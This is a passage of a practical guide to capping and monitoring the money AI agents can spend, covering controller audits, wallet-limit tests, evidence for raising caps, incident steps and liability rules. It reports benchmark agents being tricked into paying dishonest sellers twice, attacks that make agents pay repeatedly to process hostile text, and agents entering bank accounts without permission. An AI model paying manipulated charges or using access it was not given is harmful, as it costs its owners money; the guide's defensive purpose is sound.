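2. The controller looks up the limit for that action and asset. If nobody has set one, the request fails.
3. The controller checks that $2 million is within the current allowance and subtracts it. The allowance then renews over time by the token-bucket formula given earlier.
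4. The controller tells the proxy to make the deposit, and the proxy receives the tokens that represent it. The operator never holds the money.

A forgotten setting therefore blocks an action instead of allowing it, and Spark's price limits work the same way. In Spark's README, a setting of 0.995 for a stablecoin swap means that the proxy must get back at least $0.995 for each $1 it sends. The default setting of zero disables the swap. If the number were the permitted loss, as it is in most similar software, forgetting to set it would still allow trades that lose nothing, and the system would have no simple way to mark a market as forbidden.

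A fifth role, the freezer, can stop a compromised operator but can't move funds. In the early version, the freezer paused the whole controller. Later versions let it remove the operator so that a backup can take over, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. The freezer can act without waiting for a governance decision, which may take much longer.

The renewing limits restrict how fast the operator can add to a holding, but not how large the holding can become. If the allowance for one lending market is $5 million a day, the operator can put about $150 million there in a month, and all of it could be lost if that market fails. Spark's governance can also set maximum amounts for particular uses. Any investing agent with a daily limit also needs a limit on the size of its positions.

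### What Spark's auditors thought could still be lost

The security firm ChainSecurity judged in its *Code Assessment of the Spark ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2024) that a malicious operator could "only change the liquidity allocation in the worst case". A malicious freezer could temporarily stop the system. A malicious administrator could do much more, including stealing money as it moved between blockchains, so the design still depends on trusting whoever sets the limits.

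That judgement applied to an early version, which could exchange one stablecoin for another at a fixed rate but couldn't trade at market prices. Another reviewer, Cantina (2024), advised separate limits on transfers to each blockchain because some blockchains are riskier than others. Spark added these limits.

Spark has since added trading in open markets, where a bad price can transfer value to somebody else even though the proxy keeps custody of whatever it buys. According to its documentation, Spark accepts "reasonable" losses from these trades and expects whoever sets the limits to allow for a malicious operator repeatedly making bad trades. With a $5 million daily limit and a minimum return of 0.995, these losses could reach the $25,000 a day calculated earlier. Spark also allows transfers to approved outside addresses for investments that issue their tokens later, so the money leaves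 the system for a while in those cases.

Price checks are easy to get wrong. Grove, another project, built its own version of Spark's controller and added trading on the exchange Uniswap. The most serious finding in ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Grove ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2025) was a price check that had no effect. Grove had found the problem independently.

The operator had to state the minimum it would accept from a trade. The code mistakenly compared this minimum with what the trade returned instead of the value of what the proxy had sent. Suppose an attacker who controls the operator distorts the market so that $1 million of one stablecoin buys only $600,000 of another. With a setting of 0.995, the operator could pass the check by stating a minimum of $597,000, which is 99.5% of $600,000. Grove replaced the check with one based on an average price over time, which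 is harder to distort.

ChainSecurity also found that the operator could add money to one trading pool while naming a different one, so the code counted the amount against the wrong limit. Grove fixed that too.

Some risks remained after the fixes:

- **Leaving a pool at a bad price.** Grove didn't add the average-price check to withdrawals from Uniswap pools. It thought it more likely that it would need to get out in a hurry than that a malicious operator would exploit the gap. The withdrawal limits still apply, so the gap doesn't expose everything at once.
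- **Transfers after a freeze.** To buy the stablecoin USDe, the proxy approves its issuer, Ethena, to take USDC, and Ethena completes the purchase later. Removing the operator doesn't cancel the approval, so the money can still leave afterwards. If somebody compromised Ethena's minting role and worked with a malicious signer, they could take all the approved USDC.
- **Delays.** A malicious operator can keep restarting the waiting period for withdrawing staked USDe by adding a tiny amount each time. The proxy doesn't lose the money but can't use it until somebody removes the operator.
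- **Failure of an approved investment.** ChainSecurity assumed that the outside services were honest. It noted that a malicious owner of Pendle, one of these services, could cause the loss of all the money Grove had allocated to it.

The second and third risks come from an integration that Spark's controller also uses, while the Uniswap and Pendle findings concern Grove's additions. Because of the second risk, an owner who freezes an agent should cancel its token approvals at the same time.

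ChainSecurity has also reviewed an add-on that lets anybody trigger withdrawals for Spark's savers when the operator is unavailable. Transfer limits are the only technical bound on these withdrawals, so their safety depends on governance setting the limits conservatively. Spark reports that its system has operated without fault since November 2024. If nobody has compromised the operator in that time, the limits haven't been tested against the attack they were designed for.

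### What retail platforms offer

Most owners will use the settings their broker or exchange provides rather than write their own controller. In 2026, the main difference between platforms is whether the agent gets its own account. Robinhood has customers fund a separate account for the agent. The details below for Coinbase and Webull come from the Finder review described earlier, which Boston 25 News carried.

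| Platform | Where the agent trades | Money at risk without borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separately funded account | What the customer puts in that account, plus any gains |
| Coinbase | An isolated sub-account with capital limits, trade-size caps and a choice of permitted assets | What the sub-account holds |
| Webull | The customer's main brokerage account, with no separate sub-account in its disclosures | Potentially the whole account |

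For a customer who has $50,000 and wants to try an agent with $2,000, the most important protection is a separate account, as it is for payments. When Kevin Xu's agent lost its whole portfolio, the size of the portfolio determined the loss, and a cap on each trade would only have slowed the loss.

Coinbase's cap on trade size still limits the loss from a single large mistake. But if each trade costs 0.5% of its value, an agent that makes 1,000 trades of $100 in a day loses $500, a quarter of a $2,000 account. To prevent that, the owner would need to limit the number or total value of trades. Restricting the agent to heavily traded assets also helps, and would have helped against the Binance thieves.

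Before connecting an agent to a separate account holding $2,000, a customer should check whether the account allows borrowing, short selling or the sale of options. Any of these could lose more than the $2,000, and the customer would normally have to cover the loss. Automatic transfers from the customer's main account would also put more money at risk. Disabling all of these features rules out some strategies, including legitimate ones that use short sales to reduce risk, but a customer experimenting with $2,000 probably doesn't need those strategies.

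The customer should also decide what happens to profits. If the agent turns $2,000 into $6,000, it can lose $6,000, unless the platform's capital limit applies to the current value as well as to deposits. Withdrawing everything above $2,000 once a week would keep the amount at risk close to what the customer originally chose. It would also prevent the agent from compounding its gains, which would lower returns if the agent is good at trading, but a few profitable weeks are weak evidence that it is.

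## Testing the limits and deciding when to raise them

Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to the program that sent the orders. An agent's owner can check for the same fault by trying to break each limit while the wallet holds only a few dollars. Passing these tests shows that the wallet blocks the payments it should, but not that the agent spends money wisely. To judge that, the owner needs a record of the agent's purchases, which can also justify a higher cap.

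### An acceptance test with $20

Suppose a wallet holds $20. The owner sets a cap of $1 per payment and a limit of $5 in any 24 hours, and approves one recipient. The balance needs to be well above the limits, or a payment might fail because the wallet has run out of money and the owner would wrongly credit the limit. Every test payment should go to a wallet the owner controls, so that testing costs only the network fees.

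A script should send the test payments, using the agent's credentials on the agent's computer. If the owner instead asks the agent to overspend and it declines, the owner still doesn't know whether the wallet would have blocked the payment.

The first payment should be one cent to the approved recipient, and it should succeed. A wallet with a broken login would refuse everything and so appear to pass most of these tests:

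| Test | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of $1.01 | The wallet refuses it | The cap is off, or covers a different token or network |
| Six payments of $0.99 in a row | Five go through and the sixth fails | The wallet checks each payment but keeps no total |
| Four payments of $0.99 just before midnight and four just after | Five of the eight go through | The total resets at midnight, so nearly $10 can leave in minutes |
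| Ten payments of $0.99 at the same moment | No more than five go through | The wallet checks the total before recording the other payments |
| One cent to an unlisted recipient | The wallet refuses it | The list is missing on this network, or covers only contracts |
| One cent, signed with an expired key | The wallet or account refuses it | Only the agent's own software enforces the expiry |
| One cent every five seconds while the owner revokes access | Payments stop within the time the owner assumed | The exposure calculation uses too short a time to stop |

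The tests take most of a working week because a rolling limit needs 24 hours to clear after each test that uses it up. The owner should repeat the midnight test at midnight UTC if the provider's servers might use UTC.

The recipient test needs a second version, in which the agent tries to grant a one-cent token approval to an unlisted address. Circle's *Custom policies* explains that if the owner adds the USDC contract to the wallet's list of permitted contracts, the agent can approve any spender unless a separate recipient rule forbids it. Test payments won't reveal approvals the agent granted before the owner set the policy, so the owner has to look those up on the ledger.

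The revocation test measures the time from the owner's order to the confirmation of the last payment. At one cent every five seconds, the payments would reach the $5 limit after about 42 minutes, so a stop around then may be due to the limit rather than the revocation. The script should run on every machine the agent uses. Logging out of Circle's wallet clears the stored credentials only on the machine where it's done, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke AI Agent USDC Access*. The test doesn't include the hours before anybody notices a problem, so the owner has to add them to the result.

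Testing a budget for model calls takes two requests, because some meters add a call's cost only after the reply. Khan found that LiteLLM, a gateway that works this way, let through the call that exceeded the cap and refused only the next one. An owner who tested with a single expensive request would wrongly conclude that the budget didn't work at all.

Stablecoin Insider's *How to Test an AI Agent USDC Payment Before Going Live* (2026) recommends a simpler rehearsal: read the seller's price, do a dry run, check the limits and approved recipients, then make one tiny real payment. The rehearsal doesn't include a payment that is meant to fail, so it can miss a limit that appears in the settings but has no effect. The article does give useful advice on checking that the quoted price matches the drop in both the balance and the remaining budget after the successful payment. The owner should also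 check that the data arrived, because an agent that sends the wrong type of web request can pay and get only an error message.

### Test networks may not enforce the limits

Blockchain developers usually test on a testnet, a copy of the network whose coins have no value. According to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Set Spend Limits for an AI Agent USDC Wallet* (2026), Circle doesn't enforce its policies on testnets, so an owner testing there would see every over-limit payment succeed. By contrast, human.tech's *Policy Controls* suggests a $10 daily limit for testnet testing, so its wallet's limits presumably work there.

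The owner should check the current documentation before each round of tests, because these products change quickly. In the version of Circle's instructions described earlier, caps applied only to USDC and were set for one network at a time. In the newer version, they also count EURC but still exclude ether, and the owner can set a global limit across all supported Ethereum-compatible networks.

Circle also applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month when the owner hasn't set one. If a custom limit never took effect, the default would still block a $150 test payment, and an owner who ran only that test could think the custom limit was working. Circle's command for viewing limits labels each one as custom or default.

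### The Agent Money Benchmark

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested how well agents spend money when a wallet would allow the payment. They gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks, each with a budget and a required expense report. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real USDC, sent through x402 on the Solana blockchain. Ordinary code compared each charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's report.

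The tasks fell into three groups: calculation and accounting, buying data on a budget, and dealing with dishonest sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80, with no payment or budget errors. Other models did much worse, mostly against the dishonest sellers:

| Model | Calculation | Budget | Dishonest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
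| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Beam 1.0 | 81.5% | 85.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.9% | 100% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. An owner who tested only whether it kept to its budget would have rated it equal to GPT-6 Astra.

The main weakness was paying twice for the same data. Across all 12 models, sellers asked agents 108 times to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid 52 times. Sonnet paid all nine times it was asked, while Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused all nine requests.

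In one of these cases, both models had bought 12 items for a tenth of a cent each when a seller asked for a second payment for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for one cent, bringing its total to $0.022. Sonnet paid the first seller another tenth of a cent, bringing its total to $0.013. Chen and colleagues failed Sonnet for paying again, although it spent less on this task. The failure matters more if sellers learn that an agent will always pay again, because they can then keep asking until the budget runs out.

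Both agents had half their budget left, so no spending limit would have caught the second payment. Checking past receipts would have caught it, and comparing each quote with the seller's listed price would catch inflated quotes. Repeat charges and inflated quotes made up 112 of the 141 successful scams. An owner could put both checks in the policy engine, though the receipt check would need to allow repeat purchases of data that changes, such as an hourly price.

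Chen and colleagues also gave the agents 76 research questions, and the best model averaged only 74 points out of 100. GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna bought the same price data for $0.0075, but GLM scored 87 and Luna scored zero. For Claude Fable 5.2, the data cost less than a cent per question and running the model cost $2.20, so a limit on the wallet would have applied to about 0.3% of the spending.

These results are a better guide to the kinds of mistake agents make than to how often they would make them. The budgets were a few cents, each model tried each task once, and all the simulated sellers shared one wallet. *Agent Money Benchmark* also comes from BlockRun, which operates the gateway the models ran through and has a commercial interest in agents that buy data. *BazaarBench* (2026), which simulates a marketplace of buying and selling agents, describes its results as measurements of simulated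 markets, not estimates of fraud on a live platform, and the same caution applies to *Agent Money Benchmark*.

### How a clean record supports a higher cap

An agent that has made 80 payments without an error may still make errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, u, is the error rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

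(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 80 payments, u is about 3.7%. The formula comes from medicine, where *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies it to small trials in which no patient has a side effect. A quick approximation is 3/n, known as the rule of three.

At an error rate of 3.7%, the next 1,000 payments would contain about 37 errors. If each error lost the full amount allowed, the total loss would be $37 with a $1 cap and $3,700 with a $100 cap. The true rate could be far lower, but 80 payments aren't enough to show it.

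The owner can turn this around to find the highest cap the record supports. If L is the loss they would accept from errors over the next N payments:

highest cap = L/(N × u)

With L at $500 and N at 1,000, the results are:

| Clean payments so far | Upper bound on error rate | Errors in the next 1,000 | Highest cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 37 | $13 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 | $50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | $167 |
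| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $500 |

Raising the cap tenfold requires roughly ten times the track record. An attacker could still take everything the spending limit allows, so the $500 is not a worst case, and the cap also has to be an amount the owner can afford to lose.

A payment counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If an owner never compares deliveries with receipts, the agent's record will look perfect whatever it does. In the earlier example, each check cost $2, and raising the approval threshold from $10 to $50 saved about $3,300 a year in approvals. Reviewing 300 payments at that rate would cost $600, which the savings would cover in a little over two months.

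A single error in 80 payments raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3.7% to 5.8%, and the owner would need 48 more error-free payments to bring it back to 3.7%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise finds that each additional failure requires significantly more testing.

The formula also assumes that the payments are independent, which Salako and Zhao consider doubtful for much software. Failures tend to cluster, because a program that receives one difficult input often receives several like it, or because the first failure leaves it in a bad state. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a system look safer than it is. For an agent, 80 purchases of the same weather report from the same seller are closer to one trial than to 80. Sonnet's nine repeat payments out of nine also look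 more like consistent behavior than chance.

The owner has to use the same unit, either the task or the payment, for both error rates and caps. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, a trial is a whole task, which can include a dozen or more payments. A model with no payment errors in 80 tasks could still make them in up to 3.7% of tasks, and one bad task could lose several times a per-payment cap.

### Raising the cap in stages

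Waiting for 1,000 clean payments before raising any limit would make the agent much less useful in the meantime. Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem, because they can't test a new aircraft for a lifetime of flights before it carries passengers. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests asking only for enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months of safe flight then provide evidence for flying a larger fleet over the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the rollout of any new type of system this way.

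For an agent, this means a smaller N, the number of payments the owner plans for. After 80 clean payments, an owner who plans only for the next 80 faces about three errors at the upper bound of the error rate, so accepting a $500 loss would allow a cap of about $170 instead of $13. But each stage puts another $500 at risk, and somebody has to review the payments before the next stage starts. An owner who would skip the review should use the $13 cap.

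A record of small payments is weak evidence about large ones. An agent that has bought 300 pieces of data for 40 cents each hasn't dealt with anyone selling a $50 report. A person should approve the first purchases in the higher price range, perhaps 20 of them, before the agent makes any alone.

### Changes that reset the evidence

A clean record describes a particular agent buying from particular sellers. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied how much a record still counts as evidence after a change, using the example of a self-driving car that has run safely in winter and must now run in summer. Even when they assume 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter trials count as only about 120 summer ones.

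That ratio depends on their other assumptions, so an owner shouldn't apply it directly to payments, but it suggests that a record loses most of its value even when the new conditions are probably easier. Their method also assumes that the car stays the same, whereas a new model changes the agent itself. The gap between Opus and Sonnet shows how badly an owner could misjudge one model by relying on another's record, even within one family.

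| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or instructions | The record of checked purchases |
| New tool that can spend or that reads text from strangers | The record and the acceptance test |
| New sellers or a new kind of purchase | The record, for those purchases |
| New wallet, network or version of the policy software | The acceptance test |

After a change to the agent, the owner should reset its cap to the one a new agent would get. An agent that is updated every week may therefore never build up a long enough record to justify a higher cap. The owner can make resets less frequent by using a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and grouping other changes into one update a month.

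### Honest sellers and hostile ones

*Agent Money Benchmark* shows how far a clean record can mislead. Sonnet passed all 27 budget tasks, which by the formula gives an upper bound of 10.5% on its failure rate, yet it failed 73% of the time against dishonest sellers. The bound applies only to tasks like the original 27, and the tasks with dishonest sellers were different.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) found a similar gap in model bills. It describes attacks that make an agent pay repeatedly to process the same text. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025, while attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, or 136 times as much. Of the 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, four times the highest ordinary cost.

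An owner can test how the agent handles hostile sellers by setting up a fake one that charges twice, quotes above its listed price and sends the wrong data. It takes 59 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 5%. But a real attacker can watch how the agent behaves and invent a trick that the trials didn't include, so this evidence supports a smaller increase in the limit than the formula gives.

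It seems best to raise the cap only for sellers the agent has a checked record with. An owner might allow $50 per payment to those sellers and keep the cap at $1 for all others, with a combined limit of $10 a day on payments to the others. The agent could still try new sellers, and a dishonest one could take no more than $10 a day.

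## Stopping the agent and recovering the money

Even a well-tested limit lets some money out before anyone stops the agent. The time to stop, T in the exposure formula, has three parts: the time until somebody notices the problem (detection), the time from then until somebody orders a halt (decision), and the time from the order until no more payments go through (effect). In the weekend example, T was 60 hours, nearly all of it detection, because nobody looked at the wallet between Friday night and Monday morning.

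The wallet can alert the owner much sooner. An agent that spends as fast as it can will use up a $500 limit within minutes, and the wallet will then refuse its next payment. An alert on that refusal would reach the owner on Friday night. A patient thief can stay under the limit and never trigger a refusal, so the owner also needs an alert on the amount spent. For an agent that normally spends $329 a day, $400 might be a sensible threshold.

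Decisions are quickest when whoever sees the alert can freeze the agent without asking anyone. Even an unreliable alert can justify a freeze. If an agent saves its owner $2,000 a year, freezing it wrongly for a day costs about $5.50. If the alert is real, leaving the agent running for a day could cost $500, so a freeze makes sense when there is more than about a 1% chance that the alert is real.

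Short-lived keys limit how long it takes to stop an agent. If a key expires after 15 minutes and only the owner's system can issue the next one, the agent loses access within 15 minutes of the last renewal, even if the order to revoke the key never arrives. But a fault in the renewal system also stops an agent that is working properly.

If it takes 30 minutes to detect the problem, 5 to decide and 15 for the stop to take effect, the weekend exposure falls from $1,750 to about $517. Reacting faster would hardly help, because the agent can lose $500 of that at once. The $100 token bucket described earlier would reduce the exposure to about $114.

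### The order of steps in an incident

1. **Freeze the account.** This stops every payment that has to pass through it, including ones from a key the owner has forgotten.
2. **Revoke keys and token approvals.** The owner should cancel every credential the agent could reach, since a thief may have copied more than one. Token approvals need separate cancellation.
3. **Cancel pending payments.** These include scheduled transfers, open orders on an exchange and signed payments that nobody has submitted yet.
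4. **Stop top-ups.** The owner should turn them off at the account that supplies the money, where the agent can't turn them back on.
5. **Keep the records.** The owner should save the agent's logs, the wallet provider's records and the original instructions before anybody repairs or reinstalls anything.

An ordinary blockchain account has no freeze function, so the owner should first stop the top-ups and then move the remaining money to a new account with a new key. Moving the money is usually quicker than cancelling a dozen approvals one at a time, and the old approvals don't apply to the new account.

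If a bank account or card is involved, the owner should also tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has permission to pay. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, recommends contacting the bank, disputing the payment in writing, revoking the agent's access and taking screenshots of every transaction, according to Kiplinger. The written notice should state the time, because the customer's responsibility for later payments can depend on it.

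### Why ending the program isn't enough

Closing the agent's program stops it from making new decisions, but it doesn't withdraw anything the owner has granted. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops.

| What survives | How money can still leave | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A copied key | A thief signs payments on another computer | Removing the key from the account, or moving the money |
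| A token approval | The approved contract takes tokens | Setting the approval to zero |
| A signed payment or voucher | The recipient submits it later | Its expiry, or a cancellation on the ledger where the token allows one |
| A card number saved at a shop | A subscription renews | Cancelling the subscription and replacing the card |
| An open purchase mandate | Another copy of the agent uses it | Its expiry, or a block by the company that supplies the card |

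Replacing the card may not stop a subscription, because card networks often pass the new details to shops that hold the old ones. After revoking everything, the owner should use another computer to try a one-cent payment with each old credential, and treat the incident as ongoing if any payment succeeds.

### A waiting period for large payments

Delayed settlement gives the owner a second chance to stop a large payment. The account accepts the agent's request and notifies the owner, but sends the money only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel.

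If the waiting period is W hours, a freeze at time T stops every payment the agent requested in the previous W hours. The most that can be lost under the spending limit falls from b + rT to b + r(T − W), or to zero if W is longer than T. In the weekend example, a 24-hour wait would reduce the loss from $1,750 to $1,250, and a 72-hour wait would reduce it to zero.

An agent can't wait three days for a 40-cent lookup, so the delay should apply only to payments above a threshold, with a separate limit on the total of smaller payments. If that limit is $150 a day, a thief who splits payments could take $150 + $150 × 2.5 = $525 over the weekend. As with any other limit, the agent must not be able to change the delay.

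The delay ties up little money. In the earlier mix of purchases, payments of $400 come to about $200 a day, so a three-day wait ties up roughly $600, which costs $30 a year at 5% interest. Paying late usually costs more, because a hotel may sell the room to somebody else or a supplier may not ship until the money arrives. The owner can reduce this cost by releasing urgent payments early.

If nobody responds, a payment that needs approval isn't sent, while one subject to a waiting period goes out when the period ends. A waiting period is therefore better when a missed payment would do more harm than a wrong one, as with a bill that must be paid to keep a website running. For most other large purchases, approval seems safer, particularly if the owner might be on holiday.

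### Getting money back

Once a payment has gone, the owner's chances depend mainly on how the agent paid:

| Payment | Ways to recover it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Dispute the charge with the card issuer | The shop may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered |
| Bank transfer | Report it as unauthorised, or ask the bank to recall it | The bank may count it as authorised, and the recipient may have moved the money |
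| Brokerage trade | Sell what the agent bought, or buy back what it sold | The price may have changed, and nobody owes the difference |
| Blockchain transfer | Ask the recipient to return it, or ask a stablecoin issuer or exchange to freeze it | Nobody can reverse a confirmed payment |

A card is the best choice for an agent that buys from unfamiliar shops. It's less suitable for tiny purchases, where the fixed fee can exceed the price. If somebody spots a mistaken trade quickly, they can often recover part of the money. If an agent buys 100 shares at $50 by mistake and the owner sells them at $48, the loss is $200 plus fees.

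### Who bears the loss in the United States

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on headphones, and it buys a $900 pair. A law-firm analysis published by Mondaq explains how three sets of rules would treat the payment:

| Payment | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account | Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act | The customer gave the agent the login, so the payment counts as authorised even though the agent exceeded its instructions |
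| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act | The payment probably counts as authorised, because the agent appeared to have authority, but the customer may be able to dispute the goods |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

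Under Article 4A, a business can bear the loss even if the payment was unauthorised. A business that gives an agent the credentials for its security procedure therefore takes a larger risk than a consumer who gives an agent a credit card.

Regulation Z lets a consumer dispute goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the shop sent the $900 headphones the agent ordered, the customer's best chance of getting the money back is probably to refuse or return them. When a dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, and a shop with too many disputes can lose its card processor. Shops therefore have a good reason to turn agents away.

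A customer generally remains responsible for an agent's transactions until they notify the bank that they have revoked the agent's access, unless the bank breached its own security procedures. Disconnecting the agent in an app may not count as notice.

The customer might instead have a claim against the company that provides the agent, but the law on this is much less settled. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated condition, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The booking is practically useless. Courts would have to decide such cases individually, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instructions and keep transaction records, which should help both customers and companies prove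 what happened.

### The position in the UK and the EU

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if somebody used a lost or stolen card or login. A customer who was grossly negligent in protecting their login details can bear all the losses that occur before they tell the bank. The EU's second Payment Services Directive has similar rules, with a limit of €50 instead of £35.

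Neither law mentions AI agents. The customer with the $900 headphones could argue that they consented to only $200. The bank could reply that the customer consented by giving the agent their login, or that sharing it was grossly negligent. The customer seems to have more room to argue than under Regulation E, but it would be unwise to count on them winning when setting a cap.

### What banks and brokers say in 2026

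American banks tightened their terms in autumn 2026, after Meta launched its Muse assistant. The table draws on the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), and on TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* for the changes to customer responsibility at Citi, PNC and Citizens.

| Institution | Access for outside agents | Who bears the loss |
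|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Read-only data through approved services | From 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Citi | Read-only data through approved services | The customer who gave the agent access |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed, though the bank can withdraw it | From 24 November 2026, the customer, for every transaction the agent starts |
| PNC and Citizens | Not stated | The customer who gave the agent access |

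The broker Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. A customer who gets an agent past such a block could lose money and also breach the account's terms.

For an agent's own mistakes, the new terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implied. They may go further when somebody hacks the agent, because TechRadar reports that customers would be responsible for that too. A bank probably couldn't always enforce this, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it. A court would still have to decide whether the thief's payment was authorised.

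The banks' terms also don't settle what happens when the customer never gave an agent access. According to The Blaze (2026), Axios reported in October that banks had found signs of agents in customers' accounts. Many seemed to have valid logins, but some appeared to have got in without permission. Customers whose accounts were entered without permission have a much stronger claim to a refund.

Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several of these banks are building their own assistants. According to TechRadar, Citi customers who use the bank's own AI tools don't take on the extra liability. An owner who wants someone else to share the risk may therefore do better with the bank's agent, even if it can do less.

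The Finder review carried by Boston 25 News found that the brokers Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also leave investment losses with the customer. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. That could help establish what went wrong, but Robinhood doesn't promise to pay for the mistake.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers when a US brokerage firm fails, wouldn't cover an agent's trading losses either. It replaces missing assets up to $500,000, including up to $250,000 in cash. If an agent trades a customer's $10,000 down to $4,000 at a solvent broker, SIPC pays nothing because no assets are missing.

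### American Express's cover for agent purchases

American Express has promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- The card is a US credit card from American Express.
- The agent's developer has registered it and connected it to the company's system.
- The agent has sent American Express the customer's confirmed instructions.
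- The purchase differs from those instructions.
- The customer has first tried to return the goods, where that is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges. It may not apply to instructions that nobody can check, such as a request for the "best" product. If a customer asks for white Nike trainers in size 9 for under $120 and the agent orders Adidas, the mistake is easy to prove. American Express may refuse the claim if the customer asks for really nice trainers and hates the pair that arrives. The cover also wouldn't help if the agent bought the right shoes within budget but from an expensive shop.

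Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider with this protection, but the protection wasn't yet working that October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that full terms were still to come and that the system for recording instructions had no live users. Until that changes, a cardholder should assume that only the ordinary dispute process applies.

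### MetaMask's $10,000 guarantee

MetaMask advertises a guarantee of up to $10,000 a month for agent wallet transactions that pass its safety checks. The guarantee comes with Transaction Shield, a subscription that costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year. The *MetaMask Transaction Shield Limited Supplemental Terms of Use* (2025), from MetaMask's parent company, Consensys, state that the guarantee is not insurance. The terms limit it to 100 transactions a month and require a claim within 21 days.

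The exclusions matter more than the $10,000 limit. MetaMask's *How to protect your transactions with Transaction Shield* adds some that the main terms don't list. Here is how the guarantee would apply to the five routes to loss described at the beginning:

| Route to loss | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A mistaken gift, like Lobstar Wilde's | Excluded as a person-to-person transfer |
| A stranger persuades the agent to send tokens | Excluded for the same reason |
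| A stolen key | Excluded |
| Runaway model bills | Outside the guarantee, because the wallet didn't sign a transaction |
| Bad trades | Excluded as an economic loss |

It also excludes thefts through a flaw in somebody else's contract and losses from a token approval granted before the subscription began. It is most useful when a malicious website passes MetaMask's checks and then takes the wallet's tokens. Agents face that danger, but it is a small part of an owner's risk.

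The 100-transaction limit would also be a problem. The earlier agent, which spends $120,000 a year at an average of $3.28 per purchase, makes about 3,000 payments a month, so the guarantee could cover at most 3% of them. Its expected loss with a $1,477 float was $369 a year, so the guarantee would have to reimburse more than a quarter of that to recover the $99 subscription price.

It is also unclear whether agents qualify for the cover. MetaMask offers it on its agent wallet page, but states on its support page that a transaction must take place in the MetaMask browser extension. An owner should get written confirmation that an agent's transactions qualify before relying on the cover.

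### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard is a proposal for building compensation into each job an agent does. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, separate the agent's fee from the principal, which is the customer's money that the agent needs to do the job. In their example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The customer and the company that runs the agent sign an agreement that sets the task, the deadline, the $2 fee and the test for success.
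2. The customer puts the fee in escrow.
3. An underwriter, who takes on the risk for a price, asks the customer for a 20-cent premium and the company for $1 of collateral.
4. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10. The agent exchanges it and submits the receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the company receives its fee and gets its collateral back.
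6. If it failed, the customer gets the fee back and can file a claim. The underwriter pays for a covered loss up to an agreed limit, and the company may lose its collateral.

If the customer declines the premium or the company refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person accepts the full risk. A person also has to pay each premium, so the design doesn't suit an agent that makes a thousand small purchases overnight. For jobs that put only the fee at risk, such as writing a report, escrow is enough.

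The underwriter's price in their model is:

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + m)

Here p is the estimated chance of a covered failure, M is the principal, D is the collateral, and m is a margin for costs and profit. For a $1,000 job with a 2% chance of failure, $100 of collateral and a 30% margin, the premium is 0.02 × $900 × 1.3 = $23.40.

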